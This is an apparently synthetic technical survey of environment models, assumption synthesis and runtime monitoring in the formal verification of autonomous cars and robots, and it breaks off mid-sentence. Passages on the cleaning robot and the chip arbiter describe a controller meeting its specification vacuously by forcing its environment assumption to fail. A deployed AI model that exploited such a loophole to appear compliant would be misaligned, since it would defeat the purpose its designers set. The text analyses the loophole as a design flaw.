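# Environment models for autonomous systems: guarantees under uncertainty and the monitoring of assumptions

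## What an environment model is and how a guarantee depends on it

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer system does what its designers require. Chip designers use it routinely, and programmers use it to find errors in software. Researchers want the same kind of proof for autonomous systems, which are machines such as cars, aircraft and robots that sense and act on their surroundings without a person directing each step.

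A verifier, the program that searches for the proof, takes three inputs. S is a model of the system, for example a car's control software together with its brakes and sensors. E is the environment model, a mathematical description of everything outside the system that can affect it, such as other road users, the weather and the road surface. Φ is the specification, a precise statement of what the system must do or avoid. Engineers often write Φ in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, such as "the distance to every other object always stays above zero". The verifier then reports whether S meets Φ in E. If S does not, the verifier usually supplies a counterexample, a run of the system that ends in a violation.

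A yes is a guarantee that covers all the behaviour in E and nothing outside it. If E contains only drivers who brake at 8 metres per second squared or less, the proof does not cover a driver who brakes at 9. This limit matters little for a device driver, the software that connects a computer to a printer or a disk, because its designers fixed the interface and can list every signal that might cross it. It matters more on a city street, where nobody can list everything that might happen.

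### Why a proof survives a model that is too large

Engineers can model a street with an over-approximation, which is a model that contains every behaviour the real environment can show and possibly others that it never shows. If R is the set of real behaviours and M is the set in the model, the model over-approximates the environment when M contains all of R (R ⊆ M). If a verifier then proves that the system stays safe in every behaviour in M, the system also stays safe in every behaviour in R. Engineers therefore don't need to know R precisely, as long as they are sure that M contains it.

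Suppose one car follows another, both at 16 metres per second (58 km/h). When the front car brakes, the follower starts braking at 8 m/s² half a second later. It travels 8 metres before it starts braking and 16 more before it stops, 24 in all. A front car that brakes at a rate of *a* stops after 128/*a* metres, so the gap shrinks by 24 − 128/*a* metres if *a* is at least 8 m/s², and by less than 8 metres if the front car brakes more gently. Suppose also that no car on this road can brake harder than 8 m/s², but the engineers do not know this and their model allows braking at up to 10 m/s².

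With a gap of 12 metres, the verifier finds no collision, because even braking at 10 m/s² shortens the gap by only 11.2 metres. This proof also covers the real cars, which shorten the gap by at most 8 metres. With a gap of 10 metres, the verifier reports a collision that is possible in the model but not on the road, where at least 2 metres would always remain. Engineers call such a counterexample spurious.

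In *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*, Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues proved a general form of this result for programs: if the larger model is correct, so is the original. Their theorem covers specifications about every possible run, such as "the cars never touch", but not claims that something *can* happen. For example, a larger model might show that a car can merge on to a motorway, but the only run where it merges might depend on a polite driver who doesn't exist outside that model.

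Their smallest example of a spurious counterexample is a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. Merging green and yellow into one state, "go", gives a model with fewer states but more behaviours. Because green leads to yellow, "go" can now lead to itself, so the merged model contains a run in which the light stays in "go" for ever, although the real light always returns to red.

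Clarke and colleagues' program also compares each counterexample with the original. If the original cannot produce it, the program splits the merged state that allowed it and verifies again. On a Fujitsu chip design that two other verifiers had failed to handle, three such rounds led to a subtle error. This method needs an original to compare with, and none exists for a street. *Counter-example Guided Learning of Bounds on Environment Behavior* (2019) uses data instead. A program learns a cautious bound on what the environment may do, the verifier attempts the proof under that bound, and the counterexamples are used to refine it. The researchers tried this on a toy group of robots and on lane changes with recorded human driving. The learned bound contains the environment's behaviour only with high probability, so R ⊆ M is only likely to hold, and the guarantee can be no more certain than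 that.

### When other cars may do anything

In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2017, revised 2022), Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry doubted that over-approximation would be enough for autonomous vehicles. They argued that engineers may be unable even to list the features that matter in rush-hour traffic, and that if they could, a model allowing every behaviour would produce so many spurious failures that verification would be useless in practice. Later work took up the problem they posed, which was how to model the environment in a way that still permits provable guarantees when there is considerable uncertainty about it.

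A car in the next lane can physically swerve at any moment. If the model assumes that the swerve always comes at the worst moment, no controller can guarantee that it will avoid an accident. Verification then fails for careful and reckless controllers alike, so designers learn nothing from the result.

The same difficulty arises indoors. *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (Krishna, Mallik and Suman, 2026) describes a vacuum-cleaning robot that must visit every room again and again, provided that every door opens again and again. If the designers treat the doors as an opponent, the doors can satisfy this assumption and still block the robot forever, by opening while it is far away and shutting as it arrives. No strategy can then succeed in the model, for reasons that have nothing to do with any real flat.

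At the extreme, engineers could use no environment model at all. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes applying the same three-part scheme to AI in general, calling the parts the world model, safety specification and verifier. Its scale of world models includes a level with no model, where the specification must hold in every possible world. A proof at that level would cover any real environment. However, for a machine that shares a road with people, verification at that level would also produce the worst spurious failures. Designers therefore have to shrink M without excluding any part of R, and how far they can shrink it depends on what they know.

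### Degrees of ignorance, and how to write them down

In *Introspective Environment Modeling*, Seshia (2019) distinguished three kinds of uncertainty about an environment. The mildest is uncertainty about parameters, where engineers know which quantities matter and which equations govern them, but lack some number in the equations, such as the friction of a wet road. They can estimate a range for that number and have the model include every value in the range. Uncertainty about dynamics is worse because the equations themselves are unknown. For example, engineers can describe a cyclist by position and speed, but they have no law for where the cyclist will steer. With uncertainty about variables, engineers do not even know what is in the environment, which may include a child behind a parked van or a kind of object that nobody thought to model.

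Estimation methods deal with parameters fairly well, but Seshia considers unknown dynamics and unknown variables much harder. Unknown variables especially weaken the argument from set inclusion, because claiming that R lies inside M requires describing both in the same terms, and a list of cars and their speeds has no term for the child. Seshia proposes introspective environment modelling, which starts from the system and its sensors and works out in which environments the system can meet its specification. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) raises the same concern, which it calls "unknown unknowns", and adds that engineers must also verify any model of the surroundings that the software itself relies on.

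Engineers also have to choose how to represent uncertainty. A nondeterministic model lists what may happen without assigning likelihoods. For example, it might allow the front car to brake at any rate between 0 and 10 m/s². A probabilistic model adds likelihoods, such as one stop in a thousand being harder than 8 m/s². A nondeterministic model can support the claim that no collision happens. A probabilistic model usually supports the weaker claim that the probability of a collision is at most some stated value, which is often all that anyone can prove.

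The choice depends partly on where the uncertainty comes from. *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khan, Beena and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 186 studies of machines in which software controls physical processes, and found uncertainty about the environment to be among the most common kinds. It uses the standard distinction between aleatoric uncertainty, which is real randomness such as sensor noise or gusts of wind, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing enough. Weather can be both, since it varies by itself and engineers may also have modelled it badly. Probability is a good way to describe gusts, but it is a poor way to describe what engineers don't know, because nothing in a proof distinguishes an invented probability from a measured one.

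In the 2022 revision of their paper, Seshia and colleagues recommended using probabilities where engineers can estimate them reliably and nondeterminism everywhere else. A Markov decision process combines the two. At each step, it leaves some choice open and specifies the probabilities of the outcomes that can follow each choice. Where those probabilities are uncertain, the model can use a range for each.

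Probabilities learned from data can differ from the true ones, so a guarantee proved for the learned model might fail for the true one. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) addresses this problem for proofs that a system will reach its goal with probability 1. The proof is a certificate that assigns each state a number, which must fall on average by at least some margin ε at each step until the system reaches the goal. The same numbers are used for both models, but the average fall depends on the probabilities and can be smaller in the true model. The paper shows that the two averages differ by at most *B*η, where η is the total error in the learned probabilities and *B* is the longest expected time to reach the goal in the learned model. If ε exceeds *B*η, the certificate also holds for the true model. A system that takes longer to reach its goal therefore needs more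 accurate estimates of the probabilities.

Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, combine probabilities, proofs and testing. They use a programming language called Scenic to describe traffic scenes as a probability distribution, and look for a lower bound on the probability that an emergency braking system keeps its distance from the car in front. The radar is accurate if that car is wide enough, and the laser is accurate if there is no rain or snow. The team assumes both statements are true, as a manufacturer's guarantee, and proves that the system's estimate of the distance is right wherever both conditions hold. The proof covers 35% of the scenes, so only the other 65% need simulation. After eight hours of simulation, the bound was 94.59%, compared with 91.55% without the sensor guarantees. The gain was smaller for a drone flying along a wall in wind (99.81% compared with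 99.61%), where there was little room for improvement.

The team achieved the improvement by assuming that the radar performs as rated, that the brakes slow the car by a certain amount, and that the scenes on the road resemble those in the program. The figure of 94.59% does not apply where these assumptions fail, such as in a town with much more snow.

### From the proof to the world

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees*, wrote this dependence down as a rule. Let *w* be the real system and *e* its real environment. Let *m* be the model and *x* the material that went into the design, such as training data. An abstract guarantee Ĝ is a property that someone has proved of *m* and *x*. An operational guarantee G is a claim about *w* and *e*, and events on the road could refute it. An assumption A is a condition on all four together, *u* = (*w*, *e*, *m*,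 *x*). With ⊨ for "satisfies", the rule reads:

(*m*, *x* ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (*u* ⊨ A) ⇒ (*w*, *e* ⊨ G)

If the assumption A is true, a proof about the model also establishes the guarantee G for the real world. One such assumption is that the real environment does nothing that the model excludes. Another, given by Li and colleagues, is that the data seen in operation follow the same distribution as the training data. If A is false, G may still hold and the car may get through the snow, but the proof no longer gives any reason to expect it.

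The three researchers then looked for the assumptions stated in 104 papers from 2014 to 2024: 43 on verification, 36 on control and 25 on runtime assurance, which means checking and correcting a system while it runs. From each paper they extracted the guarantees, the conditions behind them and any statement of what happens when a condition fails. They followed up phrases such as "provided that" and "subject to" as well as the word "assume". They discarded conditions that nothing could falsify, such as the environment behaving reasonably. This left 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. They labelled the assumptions with 14 tags, using more than one where needed, sorted the tags into four categories, and coded a sample of 10 to 20% twice as a check.

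| Category | What the assumptions concern | Share of tags |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | the mathematical form of the model, its fidelity, neural networks | 53.8% |
| External constraints | other agents, people, faults, outside tools such as simulators | 19.0% |
| Physical | physical laws, limits of the actuators, starting states, timing | 18.7% |
| Interface and estimation | sensors and perception | 8.5% |

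Safety was the most common guarantee, at 27% of the guarantee tags. Conditions on perception made up a smaller part of the support for safety claims than for claims about feasibility or performance, even though a car cannot avoid an obstacle it does not detect. Li and colleagues single out a safety proof that, unusually, states a condition on its sensors: at most *k* measurements go missing in every window of *m*. Conditions on neural networks were rare for all types of guarantee. Most papers with a network in the loop treated it as a general kind of function and did not state which of its properties the result relied on. Many safety guarantees also held only from certain starting states.

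Some of these gaps may come from how the team selected papers. They left out research on human interaction and scheduling, so we can conclude little from the scarcity of assumptions about people and timing. They also concede that their abstraction tag is broad and may include conditions that belong under sensing, and that authors short of space may leave out assumptions they know about. Even so, the papers often don't state how good the camera has to be.

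### What a good assumption has to do

Since the guarantee rests on the assumption, it matters which assumption the engineers pick. Seshia asks for several things at once:

- It is sufficient: whenever it holds, the system meets its specification.
- It is as weak as possible, so that it rules out no more environments than the guarantee requires.
- A runtime monitor, a program that reads observations during operation, can check it from the available sensors. The time and memory this takes should grow more slowly than the record of observations, and ideally not at all.
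- It fails well before the specification does, so that the system has time to react.
- Where a person is involved, it translates into an explanation that the person can understand.

A sufficient assumption is of little use on its own, because the system formally has to satisfy "if A, then Φ", which is true whenever A is false. Krishna and colleagues point out that their cleaning robot could meet its specification without cleaning anything, by blocking a door forever so that it never opens and the assumption fails. The assumption should therefore also be as weak as possible, so that the guarantee applies in as many environments as possible.

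Weakening an assumption, however, tends to delay the warning a monitor can give. In the example of the two cars 10 metres apart, the weakest condition on the front car's braking that prevents a collision is a rate below about 9.1 m/s², because at that rate the gap shrinks by exactly 10 metres. A monitor can detect a breach of this condition only once the front car is braking. If that car brakes at 10 m/s², the collision comes about two seconds after braking starts, and the follower is already doing all it can. The engineers could instead have the monitor measure the gap and raise an alarm when it falls below 11.2 metres. That alarm comes before either car brakes, but it also sounds for every driver who stays 11 metres ahead and never brakes hard, and nearly all of those alarms are false.

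The lead time needed depends on the response. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and similar machines, starts from the premise that detecting an anomaly is useless if the response comes too late for safe intervention. The framework therefore has engineers specify, for each condition, the signal and its update rate, the threshold, the required response and its deadline, and who has the authority to resolve the event.

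An assumption can also be too weak for any monitor to check. Observation can never settle whether "every door opens again and again", since a door that has stayed shut for a week may open tomorrow. "Every door opens at least once an hour" is easy to check, but it excludes a household where someone shuts a door for a long nap. As a compromise, Krishna and colleagues developed a monitor that gives a likelihood between 0 and 1 and settles on the right answer in the long run. This requires a further assumption that, for doors that keep opening, the time between openings stays within some fixed limit, though nobody has to know the limit.

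Seshia and colleagues accepted in their 2017 version that engineers may have to use an assumption stronger than the weakest one, so that a monitor can check it and a person can understand it. The autonomous car in their example might track the traffic lights, the speed of each nearby vehicle, whether it has a human driver, and an estimate of what that driver intends. The weakest assumption over all those quantities could be a formula with dozens of terms, and a driver who has to take the wheel can act more easily on a simple warning such as "the car ahead is too close".

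## Two driving examples: finding the assumptions while the controller is designed

Seshia turned these demands into a problem for a program to solve. The program receives a model of the system S, a sensor model Σ and a specification Φ. It must return an assumption Ψ such that the system satisfies "if Ψ, then Φ" in every environment that fits Σ. Ψ may refer only to the system's own state, its sensor readings and the commands it sends to the steering and brakes, because a monitor has to be able to check Ψ. This rules out conditions on what another driver intends or on an object that no sensor detects.

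If engineers know which states the environment can be in, Σ lists the readings that each state could produce. If they don't, Σ is the set of all sequences of readings that the sensors could physically produce, so the program can start without a description of the street.

### Rewriting the specification for the sensors

For a car, the natural specification is that its distance to every object stays above zero at all times. Nobody can check this during a journey, because some objects are out of the sensors' sight and the rest of the journey hasn't happened yet. Seshia therefore replaced it with a narrower specification:

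G[0,τ] (dist(car, *o*) > 0 for every object *o* in Obj_sens)

G means "at every moment", and the brackets limit it to the next τ seconds. Obj_sens is the set of objects that the sensors currently detect.

The narrower specification is worth proving only if it implies the original one for those τ seconds, and Seshia makes this a condition of the method. In the lane-change example below, the car's lidar, which measures distances with laser light, has a range of 300 metres. This covers the whole scene, so the sensors detect every object in it. If the scene had a parked van with a child behind it, the implication would fail, and the proof would not cover the child.

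The time limit is less of a problem. Seshia sets τ to the time the car needs to stop. A car that checks at every moment whether it could still stop safely can keep driving until the check fails, and then brake.

### A neighbour who may pull out

An autonomous car drives at 20 m/s (72 km/h) in an empty lane. Five cars, A to E, are moving slowly in a line in the lane to its right, and any of them might pull out. The autonomous car drives straight on and brakes when it detects something moving into its path. Seshia assumes a braking distance of 40 metres, lanes 3 metres wide and cars 2 metres wide.

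If two cars drive side by side in the middle of their lanes, the gap between them is 1 metre. A neighbour that drifts sideways by 1 metre can therefore cause a collision, unless the autonomous car has already passed it or stopped. Seshia allows 2 seconds for stopping and arrives at this assumption:

G[0,Δ] (v_A < 1 ∧ v_B < 0.5)

Here v_A and v_B are the sideways speeds of cars A and B in metres per second, and Δ is the time between sensor readings, a few milliseconds. Cars C, D and E are beyond the braking distance, so they may move sideways at any speed.

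Seshia doesn't say how far ahead A and B are, but the limits fit distances of 20 and 40 metres. At a steady 20 m/s, the autonomous car reaches A after 1 second and B after 2. To drift 1 metre in that time, A must move sideways at 1 m/s and B at 0.5 m/s.

However, the car covers 40 metres in 2 seconds only if it doesn't brake. A car that brakes evenly from 20 m/s to a standstill has an average speed of 10 m/s, so it needs 4 seconds for the same distance. Its deceleration is 5 m/s², and after *t* seconds it has covered 20*t* − 2.5*t*² metres. It therefore reaches A after 1.17 seconds and B after 4 seconds. A now has to stay below 0.85 m/s and B below 0.25 m/s, which is half of B's previous limit.

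If the car really can stop in 2 seconds, it would have to brake at 10 m/s² and would stop within 20 metres. The shortest stopping distance in the range that Seshia gives for modern cars is 24 metres. B would no longer matter, but the limit for A would be 0.5 m/s.

| Braking | Time to stop | Distance to stop | Limit for A (20 m ahead) | Limit for B (40 m ahead) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seshia's example | 2 s | 40 m | 1 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
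| Even braking at 5 m/s² | 4 s | 40 m | 0.85 m/s | 0.25 m/s |
| Even braking at 10 m/s² | 2 s | 20 m | 0.5 m/s | none |

These figures ignore the length of the cars and assume that A and B are not moving forward. The limits fall because a braking car takes longer to reach its neighbours, which gives them more time to drift across the gap. The car has almost stopped by the time it reaches B, so the contact would be gentle, but the specification rules out any contact. The lower limit also makes false alarms more likely, because a driver who drifts half a metre in two seconds is moving at 0.25 m/s without having left the lane.

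Another problem is that the assumption limits the sideways speeds only for the next few milliseconds, while the guarantee is supposed to last until the car has stopped. Suppose that A drives straight now and swerves at 2 m/s a moment later. It crosses the gap in half a second, when the autonomous car is still too close to stop. Seshia has the car re-evaluate the condition at every step, so the monitor would detect the swerve, but too late. Engineers therefore need a further assumption that limits how abruptly drivers swerve. They could set that limit by hand or learn it from recorded lane changes, as in *Counter-example Guided Learning of Bounds on Environment Behavior*.

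Seshia found this reasoning tedious even with five cars and a perfect sensor, and wanted a program to do it, preferably as part of designing the controller. The mistake about the stopping time is another reason to automate it.

### Following a car as a game

The automatic design of a controller from a specification is called synthesis. Li, Sadigh and colleagues (2014), in *Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems*, applied it to three cars on a two-lane road, which they divided into ten squares. All three drive from left to right:

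| One lane | 2 | 4: car A | 6: car B | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other lane | 1: car C | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |

The program controls car A, whose task is to follow car B. This means A must always be able to move to a square from which it can see B. A can see two squares ahead unless another car blocks its view. In each step, A and C can move forward by up to two squares and B by one. Two cars may not share a square, and cars that are side by side may not cross each other's path.

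The program treats this as a game between the system, which moves A, and the environment, which moves B and C. In each step the environment moves first and the system responds. A controller is a winning strategy for the system, one that meets the specification whatever B and C do. If there is no such strategy, the specification is unrealisable. Even then, A can easily follow B if C stays out of the way.

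Finding a strategy for a specification in full temporal logic can take time that grows doubly exponentially with the specification's length. Researchers therefore often use a restricted form called GR(1), short for "generalised reactivity of rank 1", for which finding a strategy takes only polynomial time. A GR(1) specification requires the system to meet certain conditions if the environment meets certain others. Each condition concerns the starting state, what may happen from one step to the next, or what must happen again and again.

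In the car-following game, the environment can win. B moves to square 8 and C to square 5. If A follows to square 6, C can cut in to square 8 while B moves on to square 10. C then hides B from A, and A can't pull out to square 7 because it would cross C's path. A plan like this, which covers every reply the system might make, is called a counterstrategy. One exists whenever a GR(1) specification is unrealisable.

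### Which moves to forbid

Designers can make the specification realisable by assuming that the environment never makes certain moves. They could assume that C doesn't exist, but the guarantee would then apply only on empty roads. In *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008) looked for the fewest moves that designers would need to forbid.

Their method works on the graph of the whole game. It first finds all positions from which the two players could still meet the specification if they cooperated. It then forbids only the environment's moves that lead out of this set. The researchers proved that, for the safety part of a specification, this is the smallest set of forbidden moves that is sufficient and does not restrict the system. A program can find it in polynomial time. For things that must happen again and again, the method adds fairness conditions,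 which require the environment to make a certain move infinitely often if it has the opportunity infinitely often. Finding the smallest set of fairness conditions is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient way to do it for large games. The researchers settled for a set from which no condition can be dropped.

They also showed that there may be no single weakest assumption. Suppose a controller has to keep a lamp on until signal 1 arrives, or else keep it off until signal 2 arrives. The controller can leave the lamp on if the designers assume that signal 1 will arrive, or leave it off if they assume that signal 2 will. The weaker assumption that one of the two will arrive is not enough, because the controller has to set the lamp before either signal arrives. Designers can therefore ask for an assumption that they cannot weaken any further, but there may be several, and someone has to choose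 one.

The choice of assumption affects how the resulting system behaves, as another of their examples shows. A system must eventually grant every request but may not issue a grant straight after a "cancel" signal. The environment wins by cancelling all the time. Assuming that the environment never cancels makes the specification realisable, but the resulting system ignores the cancel signal. A better assumption is that after each request the cancelling stops at some point, unless the system has already issued a grant.

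Brenguier's *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* (2016) later matched several kinds of optimal assumption to kinds of strategy in the game. One kind refers only to the system's inputs, which is close to Seshia's requirement that a monitor can observe everything in the assumption.

The assumptions from 2008 were automata, which are diagrams of states and transitions. They were hard to read, and some automata have no equivalent formula in temporal logic. In *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013), Alur, Moarref and Topcu raised this objection and described an alternative that Li, Dworkin and Seshia had published in 2011. The user writes templates with blanks, such as "_ happens again and again", and a program fills in the blanks in every possible way to find statements that are true of the counterstrategy. Adding the negation of such a statement as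 an assumption rules out that counterstrategy. If the environment has another, the program repeats the process.

The number of ways to fill in the blanks in a template grows exponentially with the number of variables. Alur and colleagues avoided this by deriving the form of the statements from the counterstrategy. They tested their program on a lift that must visit each of three floors again and again but may move up only if someone has pressed a button. The environment wins if nobody ever presses one. With the 2011 method, a template with three variables gives eight candidates, and only one of them fits this counterstrategy. The 2013 program generated three candidates, and two of them solved the problem. One is that someone presses a button again and again. The other is that there are never two steps in a row without a pressed button, which probably wouldn't hold in a building at night.

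Alur and colleagues proved that, for the variables the user selects, their candidate assumptions are the weakest of their form. A person still has to review the list, because a candidate can be the weakest of its form and still be unreasonable. In an example much like the one with the cancel signal, two of the program's candidates amounted to assuming that nobody ever sends the signal.

### Cutting the graph before it is too late

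An assumption can be weak and easy to read and still fail only at the moment of the collision, too late to give any warning. Li, Sadigh and colleagues added lead time. When the assumption fails, the car hands control to its driver, who then has time to react.

Their program draws the counterstrategy as a graph. Each node is a position in the game, and each edge is a move by the environment followed by a legal reply from the system. The environment can win in two ways. It can reach a dead end, where the system has no legal reply, or it can keep the game in a loop where something that should happen again and again never does. The program then proceeds as follows:

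1. It condenses the graph by merging each loop into a single node. The new graph has no loops, so every path through it comes to an end.
2. It marks the dead ends and the merged loops as error nodes.
3. It excludes every edge that starts fewer than *T* steps before an error node, where *T* is the notice that the driver needs.
4. It gives each remaining edge a weight, which is the cost of raising an alarm there.
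5. It finds the cheapest set of edges that separates the starting positions from all the error nodes. This is a minimum cut, which standard algorithms find quickly.
6. It turns each edge in the cut into a condition of the form G(*a* → ¬X *b*), which means "whenever the situation is *a*, the environment does not do *b* in the next step".

Together, these conditions form the assumption. The program produces a controller that meets the specification as long as the assumption holds, and a monitor that alerts the driver when the assumption fails.

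An edge that leads straight to an error has weight 1. Any other edge has weight *p*ℓ/*c*, where ℓ is the number of steps from its start to the nearest error, *c* is the number of moves open to the environment, and *p* is a penalty that the engineers choose so that the weight stays below 1. If *p* is 0.2, an edge that starts three steps before an error has weight 0.3 when the environment has two possible moves and 0.1 when it has six. The weight grows with ℓ because an earlier alarm keeps the driver at the wheel for longer. It falls with *c* because the bad move is less likely when there are many others, assuming the environment picks at random. Real drivers don't choose their moves at random, and the researchers note that engineers can use other probabilities.

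For the three cars and *T* = 1, the program found an assumption with three parts:

- G((p_A = 4 ∧ p_B = 6 ∧ p_C = 1) → ¬X(p_B = 8 ∧ p_C = 5))
- G((p_A = 4 ∧ p_B = 6 ∧ p_C = 1) → ¬X(p_B = 6 ∧ p_C = 3))
- G((p_A = 4 ∧ p_B = 6 ∧ p_C = 1) → ¬X(p_B = 6 ∧ p_C = 5))

p_A is the square car A is in, and likewise for B and C. All three parts concern the starting position in the table above. If B stays where it is, C must not move forward in its own lane to square 3 or 5. If B moves on to square 8, C must not move up to square 5, though it may still draw level with A in square 3.

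The monitor only has to compare each position with the previous one, so the time and memory it needs for each check don't grow as the drive gets longer. But it will often raise false alarms, because C breaks the assumption as soon as it starts to overtake, and most drivers who overtake don't then cut in and block the view.

### When the condition is too simple

Conditions that cover only two consecutive steps are easy to monitor, but they can't express everything designers need. Li, Sadigh and colleagues illustrate their method with a small abstract example that shows this, although they don't remark on it. The example has one input and one output, which we can read as "the light is green" and "the car crosses". The car may cross only on green and has to cross again and again. The designers also assume that the light is red again and again.

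This specification is unrealisable because the light might stay red forever. Assuming that the light also turns green again and again would remedy this, but that assumption doesn't fit the form G(*a* → ¬X *b*). The minimum cut instead produces three conditions, one for each combination of light and car that the traffic rules allow, and each requires the light to be green in the next step. Together they mean that the light never turns red again, which contradicts the designers' assumption that it does. A guarantee that rests on both assumptions therefore applies to no junction, and the monitor would call the driver at the first red light.

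Alur and colleagues' program rejects any new assumption that contradicts the existing ones. That check would not help here, because the assumptions contradict each other only if the car obeys the rules. If the car crosses on red at every step, none of the three conditions applies, so the assumptions are formally compatible.

### Handing over to a driver

In 2013 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, described cars that drive themselves under certain conditions and give the driver "sufficiently comfortable transition time" before the driver has to take over. Li, Sadigh and colleagues derived four criteria for a handover from this statement. The decision to alert the driver must depend only on what has already happened. The car should alert the driver as rarely as possible. The alert must come at least *T* steps before an unsafe state. And the car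 must drive correctly until then, including during the *T* − 1 steps after the alert.

They proved that their method meets all four criteria, but under conditions they put in footnotes. One is that the counterstrategy forces a failure as quickly as possible, since a faster route to failure could leave the driver with less notice. Another is that every error node is at least *T* steps away from every starting position.

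The three-car example barely satisfies the condition on starting positions. The researchers quote driver reaction times of 1 to 2.5 seconds. If a step lasts one second, *T* = 1 is enough for only the quickest drivers, and the slowest need *T* = 3. But C and B can reach squares 5 and 8 in one step from the start, and from there the environment can force a failure, so even *T* = 2 can't be achieved. The engineers would have to make sure that A doesn't start following B while C is so close behind.

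*T* also covers only the time until the driver acts, and the 2014 method assumes nothing about what the driver then does. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) adds clocks and a learned model of the person to the game. The clocks let engineers state deadlines in seconds. The guarantee then holds if the person behaves as the model predicts, which is one more assumption that could fail. The section on explaining a monitor's alarm covers whether the driver understands the warning.

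*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, a survey published the same year by other researchers, approved of comparing the environment's actual behaviour with a counterstrategy, because the system then raises no alarm while other drivers behave harmlessly. But it pointed out that human intervention is possible only in some settings. A robotaxi with nobody at the wheel needs a fallback it can carry out by itself.

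The researchers leave mostly open how control returns to the automatic controller. They suggest that the monitor keep running after the handover and alert the driver when the car reaches a position from which the controller can handle the driving again.

### From three cars to real traffic

The researchers named the explicit graph as a limitation of their method, because the program must store every node separately. Three cars on ten squares have at most 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 arrangements. The six cars of the lane-change example, on a road with 100 squares, have about 860 billion. A counterstrategy graph contains only some of these arrangements, but it may contain the same one several times if the counterstrategy depends on earlier moves. In their test on a communication protocol for computer chips, Alur and colleagues processed counterstrategies with up to 25 states.

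Later programs work on formulas instead of the graph. *Efficient Reactive Synthesis* (2024) looks a fixed number of steps ahead and translates the specification into a formula of ordinary true-or-false logic. If no controller exists, the program extracts an unrealisable core, a formula that shows which requirements cannot hold for every input. It then derives an assumption from the core, for example that a certain signal never comes twice in a row. A smaller core gives a more precise assumption.

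*Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) comes close to automating Seshia's rewriting of the specification. Its algorithm takes a GR(1) specification and a list of variables to eliminate. It returns a specification that doesn't contain those variables and that implies the original one whatever their values are. If the eliminated variables are those that no sensor can measure, a monitor can check the new specification against sensor readings, at least where it has no "again and again" conditions.

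*Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* reports that the researchers' program, Grace, was faster on 8 of 12 benchmarks than an older method they had extended to handle the same problems. These times exclude translating each specification into an automaton, which both programs need to do. Grace also works out during operation which of its assumptions the environment is fulfilling.

None of these results completely replaces the 2014 method, which defines its weights and its margin of *T* steps on the edges of a graph. Designers who do not use a graph need another way to ensure that the assumption fails early enough.

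### Repairing an assumption that has failed

The environment may later break an assumption, however the designers found it. *INPROVF* (2025) defines such a violation as a combination of current sensor readings, current system outputs, and next readings that the assumption rules out. It then uses language models to repair the robot's controller. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, instead weaken the assumption until it allows what happened. They weaken the system's guarantees only if no controller can otherwise meet them. In five case studies, their program found repairs that kept every original guarantee.

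The main example from Georgescu and colleagues is an arbiter, a component that decides which of two devices on a chip may use a shared connection. The arbiter must eventually grant every request, but it may not grant any while the connection is locked. The original assumption is that the connection is never locked. When a lock occurs anyway, an earlier repair method drops both this assumption and the rule about locks. Georgescu and colleagues consider that wasteful and give two alternatives that keep all the guarantees.

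One alternative is to assume that the connection is unlocked again and again. This is reasonable, but no monitor can establish that the assumption has failed, as with the doors that open again and again. The other is to assume that the connection is never locked while a device has a grant. This is logically the same as the arbiter's own rule that it grants nothing while the connection is locked. The arbiter could therefore use the same loophole as the cleaning robot and break the assumption by granting a locked connection. If the lock were permanent, it would have to do this, because it could not grant the waiting requests in any other way.

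### Squares and perfect sensors

Dividing the road into squares hides the kind of movement that mattered in the lane-change example. A car 2 metres wide in the middle of a 3-metre lane touches its neighbour after drifting 1 metre. Its centre is then still half a metre inside its own lane, so a model that assigns each car to one square shows two cars safely side by side. Such a model is not an over-approximation, so a proof about it doesn't carry over to the road. Engineers can correct this by counting a car as present in every square that it touches or could touch before the next step. The model then has less free space than the real road and produces more spurious failures.

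*Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017) does without squares by using signal temporal logic, which can describe continuous quantities such as speed and distance. When no controller can meet the specification, the method diagnoses the reason, suggests a repair and transfers control to a person. Seshia regarded this line of work as a starting point that researchers still had to extend to highly adversarial environments.

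The assumption of perfect sensors is harder to remove. Suppose that the lidar measures each car's sideways position to within 2 centimetres. If the monitor calculates the speed from two readings 5 milliseconds apart, the result can be wrong by up to 8 m/s, which is too inaccurate to check a limit of 0.25 m/s. If the readings are half a second apart, the error is at most 0.08 m/s. The monitor then has to raise the alarm at a measured speed of 0.17 m/s to catch every car that exceeds the limit. The lower threshold causes more false alarms, and waiting for the second reading shortens the lead time by half a second.

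Seshia expects realistic sensor models to be easier to build than environment models, because there are far fewer types of sensor than possible environments. But how well a sensor works depends on its environment. In the *ScenicProver* study, the manufacturer's guarantee for the laser applied only when there was no rain or snow, so a monitor that relies on the laser also needs information about the weather.

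## Control software: learning input conditions from simulations

A program can list every way the environment could win on a road of ten squares, because the road has so few positions. Such a list is rarely available for control software. Engineers often design this software in Simulink, a graphical language whose blocks stand for operations such as adding two quantities or looking up a value in a table. They can run the model on any input and record the output, but it may have hundreds of blocks, some of them neural networks. Its inputs are signals, quantities that vary over time, such as the position of a throttle. The component's environment is whatever produces those signals, so an assumption about the environment becomes a condition on the inputs.

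Mohammadinejad, Deshmukh and Puranic (2020), in *Mining Environment Assumptions for Cyber-Physical System Models*, looked for such conditions by running simulations. One of their models is a car's automatic transmission. They wanted to know which throttle signals guarantee the specification that the engine never exceeds 4,500 revolutions per minute (rpm) and the car never exceeds 120 miles per hour.

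### A formula for a signal

The team wrote specifications and assumptions in signal temporal logic. For the first 20 seconds, the engine's part of the specification is:

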